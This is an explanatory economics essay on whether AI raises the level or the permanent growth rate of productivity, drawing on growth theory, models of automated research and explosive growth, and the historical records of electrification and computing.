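# Level effects and growth-rate effects of AI in early economic data

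## Level effects, growth effects, and why they look alike at first

A new technology has a level effect if it raises a country's output to a higher level, after which growth returns to its old pace. It has a growth effect if it makes output grow faster permanently. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have disagreed about which effect artificial intelligence (AI) will have. Early data are a poor guide because a level effect takes years to spread through an economy, and growth is also faster during that time.

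### Output per hour and what moves it

The quantity in dispute is usually labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. It can rise because people find better ways of working, or simply because employers give them more equipment. To isolate better ways of working, economists use total factor productivity (TFP), which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes as output set against labour and capital together. Growth in equipment and other capital per hour worked is capital deepening. In yearly growth rates the pieces add up, roughly, as follows:

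growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

If capital earns 30 percent of national income and firms add 3 percent to capital per hour, output per hour rises by 0.9 percent with no change in TFP. Building many data centres can raise labour productivity in this way even if the software they run makes nobody else more efficient.

Better technology also makes new equipment worth buying, so TFP growth tends to bring capital deepening. The economist Robert Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), fitted a standard growth model to US figures for 1909 to 1957. In that model, technology improved by about 1.05 percent a year while output per head grew by 1.4 percent, and the difference came from the extra capital that better technology attracted.

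Quarterly productivity figures are noisy and swing with booms and recessions. Trend productivity growth is the rate that remains after economists remove the noise and the business cycle. The American trend has been very steady over the long run. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr put the growth of US output per head since 1870 at about 1.9 percent a year, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the computer. To have a growth effect, AI would have to cause a lasting change in a rate like this.

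### Two paths from the same starting point

On an ordinary chart, steady growth curves upwards. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, it is a straight line, and the slope of the line is the growth rate *g*:

log of output per hour in year *t* = log of output per hour at the start + *g* × *t*

A growth effect makes an economy's growth path steeper, while a level effect moves the economy to a higher, parallel path. Lucas defined level effects as changes that "raise or lower balanced growth paths without affecting their slope". On a balanced growth path, output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates. Moving to the higher path takes time, and the faster growth during the move is called transitional growth.

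Suppose output per hour starts at 100 and would grow by 1.5 percent a year without AI. On path A, AI raises the level by 10 percent, spread evenly over ten years, and adds nothing after that. On path B, AI permanently adds one percentage point to annual growth.

| Years from start | No AI | Path A (level effect) | Path B (growth effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 107.7 | 113.0 | 113.1 |
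| 10 | 116.1 | 127.7 | 128.0 |
| 20 | 134.7 | 148.2 | 163.9 |
| 30 | 156.3 | 171.9 | 209.8 |

For the first decade, growth is 2.47 percent a year on path A and 2.50 percent on path B. The gap of 0.03 percentage points is far smaller than the normal variation in the data, so nobody could detect it. In the eleventh year, growth on path A drops back to 1.5 percent, while path B stays at 2.50 percent. After thirty years, the economy on path B is 22 percent larger than on path A.

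These numbers match so closely because they were chosen to match. But a one-time gain spread over several years can always look like faster growth over the same period. One extra point of growth for ten years, for example, looks the same as a one-time gain of about 10 percent that takes ten years to arrive. The longer the faster growth lasts, the larger the one-time gain needed to explain it. After thirty years on path B, that gain would have to be 34 percent, which is much harder to believe of a single technology. A rise in measured growth is therefore not enough to establish a growth effect, and data from the first decade of the rise may barely help distinguish it from a level effect.

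Path A resembles the effect of past general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies used across the whole economy, such as electricity. Chad Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), for the Economic Innovation Group, puts their contribution at 1 to 1.5 extra points of annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Path A's one extra point for ten years is at the low end of that range.

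Real adoption is also less tidy than path A. It usually starts slowly, speeds up and then tapers off, so the boost to growth rises to a peak and then falls. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects this pattern. According to Cunningham's (2025) compilation, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the group projects that AI will raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, with its yearly contribution to growth peaking at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Growth accelerates until the peak, so an observer in 2031 could easily mistake it for the start of something much bigger.

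The same arithmetic helps in reading forecasts, because many state a level effect in the units of a growth effect. Lucas pointed out that removing trade barriers that cost 5 percent of output, an inefficiency he thought enormous, adds only half a point a year to growth if the gain takes ten years to arrive, and then the extra growth stops. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years, which is a one-time gain of some 15 percent. Cunningham's table lists this estimate under "annual excess growth", in the same column as models in which growth speeds up without any planned end, so the column alone doesn't show the difference.

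### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

If the first years of data cannot separate the paths, we can instead ask what kind of technology AI is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions into three classes, each with a historical example.

The light bulb is an example of an invention whose productivity gains end at saturation. Better lighting let people see what they were doing and work with fewer accidents, and the gain was large because nearly all work needs light. Once every workplace had bulbs, adding more did not raise productivity further. Output per hour stayed higher, but its growth returned to trend, as on path A.

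The electric dynamo represents general-purpose technologies. Factories first used electric motors in place of the belts and shafts that carried power from a steam engine, which saved energy. Then owners discovered that machines with their own motors could stand anywhere, and they rearranged the factory. Each follow-on invention like this raises growth until its use saturates, as the light bulb did, and because these inventions overlap, growth stays high for longer. The core technology also keeps getting cheaper and better, which keeps raising the level the economy is moving towards. For AI, Baily, Byrne and colleagues point to the price of computing on Nvidia's graphics chips, which fell by about 24 percent a year between 2007 and 2024.

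"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" uses the compound microscope as an example of an invention in the method of invention. A microscope makes research cheaper, which leads to more discoveries in every field that uses it. According to the paper, such tools should produce a sustained rise in productivity growth.

Only the light bulb is clearly a level effect. A dynamo produces a series of level effects, which amounts to a growth effect only while new uses keep arriving. A microscope raises growth permanently only if a given improvement in research tools keeps yielding faster progress year after year, and growth models disagree about whether it does. The classification therefore gives some indication of how long transitional growth might last, but not of which path the economy is on.

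Baily, Byrne and colleagues judge that generative AI has the marks of both a dynamo and a microscope. They acknowledge that their case for wide adoption is the weakest part of the argument, and their evidence on research concerns how people use AI more than what they discover with it. Their 2025 conclusion was more modest than this classification might suggest, as they called the signs encouraging for the *level* of productivity and said that the contribution to growth would depend on how fast the economy reached that level. In the peer-reviewed version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), they go further and expect higher labour productivity growth, with a wide range of possible sizes and dates.

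The 2026 version also notes that the baseline, growth in recent decades, already includes a contribution from earlier machine learning and other information technology, and that this contribution may be fading. If it is, generative AI would have to match it just to keep growth where it is. The economist Timothy Taylor makes a similar point about the long American record in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), on the blog Conversable Economist. He suggests that the extraordinary inventions of the past 150 years may have been what it took to hold growth at 2 percent. If so, AI could raise growth a great deal compared with a world without it and still leave the measured trend unchanged.

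### An early projection for AI

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, drew the two effects on one chart months after ChatGPT appeared. The first channel is more efficient production. Under Hulten's theorem, a productivity gain in one sector raises total output by the gain times the sector's share of the economy. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of the economy, total output rises by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. The second channel is innovation. Scientists, engineers and managers also do cognitive work, and if AI helps them invent and spread new methods faster, productivity itself grows faster.

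Their chart has three lines over twenty years. The baseline grows by 1.5 percent a year. The "Level" line adds the 18 percent over ten years and then returns to the baseline rate. The "Level+Growth" line adds the same 18 percent plus one extra percentage point of growth every year. Compounding those assumptions from 100 gives about 135, 159 and 193 after twenty years. They remark that the upper two lines are barely distinguishable at first, which is fair for a year or two, since the lines are 2 percent apart after two years.

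The extra percentage point of growth is a generous assumption. In the essay's own example, AI makes the labour behind innovation 20 percent more productive, which raises growth from 2 percent to 2.4 percent. By the same reasoning, AI would have to make that labour two-thirds more productive to raise growth from 1.5 percent to 2.5 percent. Even in this optimistic essay, the 18 percent level effect has better support than the growth effect, because it depends only on the productivity gain in the affected tasks and their share of the economy. But the assumed gain of 30 percent across all cognitive work was itself a guess from a handful of early studies.

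### Growth that keeps accelerating

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek also briefly mention that if AI helps to improve AI, the growth rate might itself keep rising. The path would then bend upwards on a logarithmic scale. The extreme case is explosive growth, which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers on AI and growth, define as world output growing by 30 percent a year, according to AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*.

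How soon a growth effect would stand out from a level effect depends on the shape of its path. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes two scenarios for the world economy. In the milder one, AI adds 7 percent to output over ten years, which raises annual growth by 0.68 of a point above a trend of 2.07 percent, and growth then returns to the trend. In the other, growth rises in a straight line from 2.07 percent to 18 percent over the twenty years to 2045, or by about 0.8 of a point each year. After one year of this rise, growth in the two scenarios is still close, at roughly 2.8 and 2.9 percent. The accelerating economy is growing by about 4.5 percent after three years and 6 percent after five, while the milder one is still growing by about 2.8 percent, so the difference would be obvious by then.

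Accelerating growth may not be visible so quickly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which slow-improving tasks hold back fast-improving ones. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their results that output would be about 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. Four percent over fourteen years averages about 0.3 percentage points a year. Wynne and Derr call a boost of that size for one decade a reasonable scenario for AI, and estimate that it would leave Americans only a few thousand dollars per person better off in 2050. For a decade or more, then, a level effect and the slow beginning of an explosion could produce much the same figures.

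### Why the difference matters

The difference between the paths matters for incomes because growth compounds. In the worked example, output per hour doubles after 47 years without AI, 40 years on path A and 28 years on path B. How much of that gain reaches workers depends on how income divides between wages and capital.

Governments face the problem sooner, because they budget on long projections. According to the National Academies, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2022 that productivity growth half a percentage point above its baseline would leave federal debt about 40 percent lower relative to GDP by 2052. A level effect also helps the budget, but it raises growth only temporarily. If the economy were on path A, a treasury that saw ten years of 2.5 percent growth and expected it to continue would overestimate the tax base by 22 percent by year thirty. The productivity surge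 that came with computers lasted about ten years. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek note that the US federal budget was in balance from 1998 to 2001, during that surge.

Confusing level effects with growth effects can mislead forecasts of transformative AI in both directions. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. People who expect it soon may take an extra percentage point of growth as a first sign, but a large one-time rise in the level of output would also add a point while it was under way. A decade of modest growth, in turn, does not rule out acceleration later. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the great majority of the tasks that now hold production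 back.

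## What growth theory says would cause each effect

A country can grow faster permanently only if some source of its output keeps compounding without diminishing returns. Growth economists broadly agree that extra machines cannot do this as long as people have to work with them. They disagree about whether research can, and most of the case for a growth effect from AI depends on research.

### More capital, or one better technology

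Robert Solow's growth model, from the 1950s, has two inputs, capital and labour, and takes the pace of technological improvement as given. Each year people invest part of their output in new capital, while some of the old capital wears out. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so eventually investment only replaces worn-out machines and equips new workers. From then on, output per worker grows as fast as technology improves. *Ideas and Education* (Dowrick, 2004) gives this as the reason that investment in machinery cannot drive long-run growth.

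Suppose capital earns 30 percent of national income. A country that raises investment from 20 to 25 percent of output eventually raises its output per worker by about 10 percent (1.25 to the power 0.3/0.7). An invention that gives TFP a one-time 10 percent increase eventually raises output per worker by about 15 percent, because it also makes more capital worth buying. Neither changes the long-run growth rate. If each year capital wears out at 5 percent, the workforce grows by 1 percent, and output per worker grows by 1.5 percent, then the economy covers half the distance to its new path in about 13 years.

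An AI system that made everyone 10 percent more productive and then stopped improving would have a level effect, and so would a boom in building data centres. The exception is a world in which machines can do the work people do. Capital then never runs short of workers, its returns stop diminishing, and investment can sustain growth by itself. William Nordhaus has examined this possibility. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the main models, treats the arrival of such machines as the central question for production.

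Solow's model does not explain the pace of technological progress. According to the International Monetary Fund's magazine Finance & Development (2006), even the best macroeconomic models of about 1980 implied that national policy could change the level of income but not steady-state growth.

### Where new ideas come from

Later models brought research inside the theory with an idea production function. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes out the version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In slightly different notation it is:

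new knowledge per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the knowledge accumulated so far, R is research effort, and δ is the productivity of research. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower the more researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if, on balance, past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if they make new ones harder because the easy ones have already been made. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so in the simplest version output per worker is proportional to A.

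Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate:

growth of knowledge = δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

The rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. If research effort grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. If knowledge grows at rate g, the bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives:

long-run growth = λn / (1−φ)

As long as φ is below 1, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows, not on the number of researchers or the productivity of research, δ. A country that doubles its laboratories once therefore gets a level effect.

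### What happens when research tools improve

Suppose AI doubles δ, so that the same scientists make discoveries twice as fast, as in the microscope case. Growth doubles at once, but the denominator of the fraction then grows faster than the numerator, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. The stock of knowledge stays larger than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 2^(1/(1−φ)). That is a 26 percent increase if φ is −2, the value that Jones and Tonetti use.

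Growth returns slowly to its long-run rate. When growth is a small amount x above that rate, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top by (1−φ)x, so the growth rate falls by that proportion each year. Multiplying this by the long-run growth rate, λn/(1−φ), gives an annual decline in x of λn × x. With λ = 1 and research effort growing by 2 percent a year, the extra growth shrinks by 2 percent a year, a half-life of about 35 years. φ affects the size of the eventual gain but not how long the extra growth takes to fade.

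A full doubling is large enough that the extra growth fades faster at first. Half of it is gone in about 20 years and half of the remainder in about another 25, after which the half-life approaches 35 years.

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ is exactly 1, so the denominator drops out, growth equals δ × R^λ, and doubling δ doubles growth permanently. In the table, both economies start out growing at two-thirds of a percent a year, and research productivity then doubles in each. Research effort grows by 2 percent a year in the φ = −2 economy and stays constant in Romer's.

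| Years after the doubling | Growth, φ = −2 | Growth, φ = 1 | Gain in level, φ = −2 | Gain in level, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33% | 1.33% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.13% | 1.33% | 6% | 7% |
| 20 | 1.00% | 1.33% | 10% | 14% |
| 50 | 0.82% | 1.33% | 18% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.72% | 1.33% | 23% | 95% |

After ten years the growth rates are 0.2 points apart and the levels differ by about 1 percent. On path A in the earlier worked example, growth fell back abruptly after a decade, which an observer could see. A level effect that works through research produces no such abrupt drop, and half a century later the economy is still growing about a fifth faster than it used to.

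Jones objected to Romer's equation in 1995 because research effort had multiplied while growth stayed steady. If φ and λ are both 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth, so research effort growing by 2 percent a year would raise growth sevenfold in a century. Trammell and Korinek describe the same pattern of rising research effort and steady growth in the leading economies over more than a century. This is strong evidence against the simple Romer equation. It is weaker evidence for any exact value of φ, because the usual estimates identify only the ratio λ/(1−φ), and λ and 1−φ could both be very low or both be very high.

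Theorists who wanted to keep permanent growth effects in their models had to explain why more researchers had not produced faster growth. Trammell and Korinek describe two explanations. Research may consist largely of steps that must happen one after another, so extra researchers soon add nothing. Or faster innovation may shorten the time each inventor can profit before a rival takes over, which discourages investment in research. If either limit is strong enough, automating research need not raise long-run growth, so rejecting Jones's theory does not by itself strengthen the case that AI will have a growth effect.

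### When research staff can be copied

In Jones's formula, AI could raise long-run growth by raising n, the growth rate of research effort. Human researchers take decades to raise and educate, while copies of an AI system need only computing power. AI research can also make each copy cheaper to run.

In Ord's analysis, A now stands for the efficiency of AI software. AI then supplies research labour equal to computing power multiplied by A, so R itself contains A, and the exponent on A in the idea production function rises from φ to φ + λ. With computing power held constant, progress accelerates on its own if φ + λ exceeds 1, or equivalently if λ/(1−φ) exceeds 1.

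Estimates of that ratio differ greatly between fields. For the American economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite about one-third. The estimate rises to about three-fifths after adjusting for the fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grew, which would not happen with copies of the best AI model. The ratio is around 5 for semiconductors and seems to be above 1 for AI software, at least before accounting for the contribution of discoveries made in other fields. So the loop might sustain itself in chips and AI software but be far too weak to do so in the wider economy.

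Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a further obstacle inside AI research. If AI systems only become cheaper to run, the tasks that only people can do limit progress. If AI systems learn more tasks but become no cheaper, a fixed supply of computing power has to cover more work. For the loop to sustain itself, both kinds of progress must be fast enough relative to the research effort they take. Against a threshold of 1, Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks AI can do and 1.07 for efficiency. The uncertainty is wide enough that the loop sustained itself in only 49 percent of simulations. The model also leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments.

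Ord adds that even a self-sustaining loop need not make progress approach infinity in a finite time, since that requires the time each cycle takes to shrink towards zero. These results are all about AI progress, and faster AI progress speeds up economic growth only if the rest of the economy can use it.

### When output pays for research

A broader feedback loop runs through the whole economy. Higher output pays for more machines, the machines do research, and better technology raises output again. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which machines do all the research but production still needs people. Research effort then grows along with output, and long-run growth rises from λn/(1−φ) to λn/(1−φ−λ), where n is now the population growth rate. If λ/(1−φ) is one-third, growth rises from n/3 to n/2. With population growing by 1 percent a year, automating all research would permanently add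 about 0.17 percentage points to annual growth.

In this case, AI has a small permanent effect on growth but could have an enormous temporary one during the transition. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and that this capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

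Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, allow machines to do part of the work in both research and production. In the version that Trammell and Korinek present, let α be the exponent on capital in producing goods and ξ its exponent in producing ideas. With a constant population, growth accelerates without limit if

ξ / (1−α) > 1−φ

If the two sides are equal, growth is steady. If the left side is smaller, sustained growth still requires a growing population. With φ = −2, the right side is 3. For the left side to be larger, α would have to exceed two-thirds, about double capital's present share of income, even if machines did all the research (ξ = 1). Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, arrive at nearly the same figure, 0.68, but do not think it would be hard to reach, because α would approach 1 if AI could replace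 workers generally. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much ordinary production AI can take over.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) estimate a much lower threshold for explosive growth. They divide the economy into sectors whose research benefits the others. Returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere, so automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the long-run growth rate doubles at 8 percent automation, and growth becomes explosive at 13 percent. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, and output approaches infinity within six years.

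The 13 percent threshold refers to tasks that AI performs in place of workers, on a scale that investment can keep expanding, so a survey in which more than 13 percent of workers use AI would not show that the economy had passed it. The threshold also depends on an assumption that Davidson and colleagues spell out in a column on the same work, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Their basic model combines the output of different tasks in Cobb-Douglas form, which rules out bottlenecks because plentiful output from the tasks AI does can make up for scarce output from the rest.

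### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti make the opposite assumption, that tasks are poor substitutes, so the scarcest task limits total output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, compared with 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2 percent if the elasticity were 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Aghion and colleagues had likewise concluded from William Baumol's work on "cost disease" that growth depends on what is essential and hard to improve.

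In models of this kind, automation can also account for growth before AI. Trammell and Korinek show that if capital is abundant and firms automate a constant fraction of the *remaining* human tasks each year, output grows at a constant rate. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives 2 percent growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of TFP growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if automation had stopped in 1950. AI that only maintained the past pace of automation would therefore leave the growth rate unchanged. A temporary increase in that pace would have a level effect, and a growth effect would require a permanent increase.

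In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation also produces ideas, which lead to more automation. When they calibrate the model to American private business as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. The feedback eventually raises growth to 19 percent a year, but weak links make the rise extremely slow. When they let machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030, and explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. So far, American growth has stayed far closer to the first simulation.

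Their historical inputs are less certain than these figures suggest. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to date the automation of each task. In their main estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If automation proceeded at half the measured rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but argue that new tasks may come within AI's reach fast enough to offset the drag. With weak links, the main question is therefore how quickly the share of tasks that AI performs rises, and whether it can reach 100 percent, rather than how large the share is at a given time. Benjamin Jones (2025) reaches a compatible view of research itself, where the gain depends on the share of tasks AI does, how well it does them, and how tight the bottlenecks are.

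### How large a level effect can be

Level effects can be large even when some tasks are bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu measure how easily tasks substitute for one another with a parameter ρ, which is 0 in the Cobb-Douglas case and more negative as bottlenecks become more severe. If AI supplies unlimited amounts of a fraction f of all tasks, and the people and machines that did those tasks move to the rest, output is multiplied by (1−f)^((1−ρ)/ρ). At ρ = −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, this is (1−f)^−2. One factor of 1/(1−f) comes from the end of shortages in the automated tasks, and the other from the added workers and machines in the remaining ones.

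| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by | Extra growth per year if spread over 10 years | If spread over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 4 | 15% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 58% | 17% |

Every row is a level effect. Yet automating half of all tasks over a decade would produce growth of about 15 percent a year, faster than any large economy has sustained. Automating 90 percent of tasks would push growth to at least 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, unless it took more than about 18 years.

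Jones and Tonetti get a much smaller number from a similar exercise. They suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of output, and find that total output rises by less than a fifth. With the same one-third share and elasticity of 0.3, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a rise of almost 80 percent. The results differ only because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu move all the displaced workers into those tasks. For the larger figure to hold, former accountants would have to become useful electricians and nurses. That takes time, which spreads out the gain and lowers the growth rate.

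Erdil and Besiroglu list other reasons for caution and rank this argument below them. The supply of AI would be limited. If AI never added more than nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with complete automation. They also concede that they have no good estimate of the share of tasks that AI will leave to people.

### Telling the effects apart within a lifetime

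The distinction between level and growth effects may matter little in practice, since a level effect can last fifty years or bring 15 percent growth. Temple (2003), in *The Long‐Run implications of Growth Theories*, argued that economists' traditional emphasis on long-run outcomes is often misguided and gives too much weight to knife-edge assumptions, such as Romer's φ = 1. If φ is 0.99 instead, λ is 1 and long-run growth is 2 percent, research effort must grow by 0.02 percent a year, and a small boost to growth has a half-life of about 3,500 years. In theory this is a level effect, but no data that anyone alive will see could distinguish it from a growth effect.

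Jones and Tonetti's simulations show the same difficulty. In their calibration to private business, growth eventually becomes very slow if people always keep a few essential tasks, and explodes if everything is automated. Yet output in the two cases is indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

Temple's objection rules out classifying AI's effect by watching slow changes in output. It does not apply to fast changes, because growth above 6 percent by 2030 would be hard to miss. It also does not prevent economists from measuring the causes. According to Davidson and colleagues, the conditions for explosive growth depend on labour's share of income, the returns to research effort, and the share of tasks that AI performs, all of which economists can observe now. Tadepalli estimates that knowing the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about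 whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

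## Electricity and computers: how long the gains took and when they ended

American productivity statistics cover two general-purpose technologies, electricity and computers, from their early years to well past their peak. Each spread for decades with little visible effect on output per hour. Productivity growth then rose sharply for about ten years and fell back. Economists mostly accept this outline but disagree about whether each boom was a one-time gain or part of a series of inventions that keeps growth going.

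### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but by 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, wrote about this delay in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to his article, he argued that such technologies raise productivity only after people have rebuilt their workplaces around them, which takes decades. He returned to the argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

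*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes factories before electrification. One steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and turning them used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a broken shaft stopped work in the whole room.

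Many early buyers of electric motors put one where the steam engine had been. In textile mills, a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms through the old shafts and belts. From the 1890s, owners began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product, so this saved less than 1 percent of total costs.

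The larger gain came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had hung, and put up lighter, single-story buildings. At a meeting in 1901, an engineering professor reported that factories often got 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Such reports came from enthusiasts and probably overstate the average factory's gain. Even so, engineers knew what the motors could do nearly twenty years before the gains appeared in productivity statistics.

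The delay made economic sense because steam-powered factories still worked and replacing them early did not pay. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, since each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Electricity got cheaper slowly at first. David estimates that its real price fell 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, about 7 percent a year over the next decade, and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. Meanwhile, many owners added motors to their existing shafts and belts, so they paid for two systems without reorganising their factories. Firms finally put up new buildings designed around unit drive during the investment boom of the 1920s.

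Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machinery followed an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flattening top:

| Year | Share of machine power from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | just under 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

### The surge of the 1920s

For about three decades before 1919, TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). A later version of the essay, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, puts the rate for the 1920s at 6 percent. The surge was broad within manufacturing, where growth picked up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, but much weaker elsewhere. Over the decade TFP rose by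 76 percent in manufacturing, 22 percent in the private economy as a whole, and 14 percent in farming.

Electricity explains only part of the gains. David compared industries and found that about half of manufacturing's five-point acceleration was associated with the spread of motors that drove individual machines. Industries that bought such motors may also have had better managers or newer buildings, so the motors may not have caused even that half. David and Wright give equal attention to the labour market. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans arrived each year, but war and then legislation cut off the flow. By the 1920s, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often.

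Devine's index of output per hour in manufacturing, which comes from John Kendrick's historical estimates, continues to 1953 and so covers what happened after the surge. It implies these growth rates:

| Period | Growth of output per hour in manufacturing, per year |
|---|---|
| 1889–1919 | 1.3% |
| 1919–1929 | 5.6% |
| 1929–1953 | 2.1% |

Most of the extra growth disappeared within a decade, as expected from a level effect. But growth stayed above 1.3 percent, and David and Wright believe the 1920s began a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. This is some support for a long-lasting growth effect in manufacturing, although the years after 1929 also include a depression, a world war and many inventions unrelated to the electric motor.

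The case is much weaker for the economy as a whole. David reports that TFP growth, adjusted for the changing quality of workers and equipment, stayed near 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 and was only slightly higher after 1929 than before. The surge that tripled or quadrupled productivity growth in factories is barely visible in this long-run national trend.

Steam took longer than electricity to raise growth, and its effect was smaller. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) estimates how much each technology added to annual output growth, counting both the equipment itself and efficiency gains in making and using it. In Britain, steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year before 1830 and 0.26 points from 1830 to 1860, mostly through railways. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004) finds that steam's effect peaked about a hundred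 years after James Watt's engine of 1769, because only the high-pressure engines that came after 1850 realised its potential. In the United States, electricity added 0.56 points a year between 1899 and 1929, and nearly a full point in the 1920s. The electricity estimates are probably too high for the early years, because Crafts had to use 1925 figures for electricity's share of the capital stock.

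### Solow's paradox and the computer boom

In 1987, Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The puzzle became known as the productivity paradox. David thought the computer age had only just begun. Computers supplied 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. He estimated that the economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as the factories of 1900 were electrified.

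He also compared early office computing to group drive. Offices bought general-purpose personal computers and used many of them as terminals for the old mainframe. Staff produced better-looking reports, but the organisation of work hardly changed. Crafts thought the paradox came mostly from unrealistic expectations. Information technology (IT) added about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth between 1974 and 1990, at least as much as electricity had added at a comparable stage.

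The boom came in the second half of the 1990s. According to Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group, output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice its rate in the 2010s. As late as January 2000, David described most academic economists as waiting to see whether the improvement was merely cyclical.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, divided IT's contribution to growth into two parts. One part comes from using IT, which is capital deepening in computers and software. The other comes from making IT. Computer and chip makers became much more efficient, and that raised the average for the whole economy. Crafts reproduces their estimates, in percentage points of annual growth:

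| Source of growth | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using IT | 0.52 | 0.57 | 1.36 |
| Making IT | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Total, rounded | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

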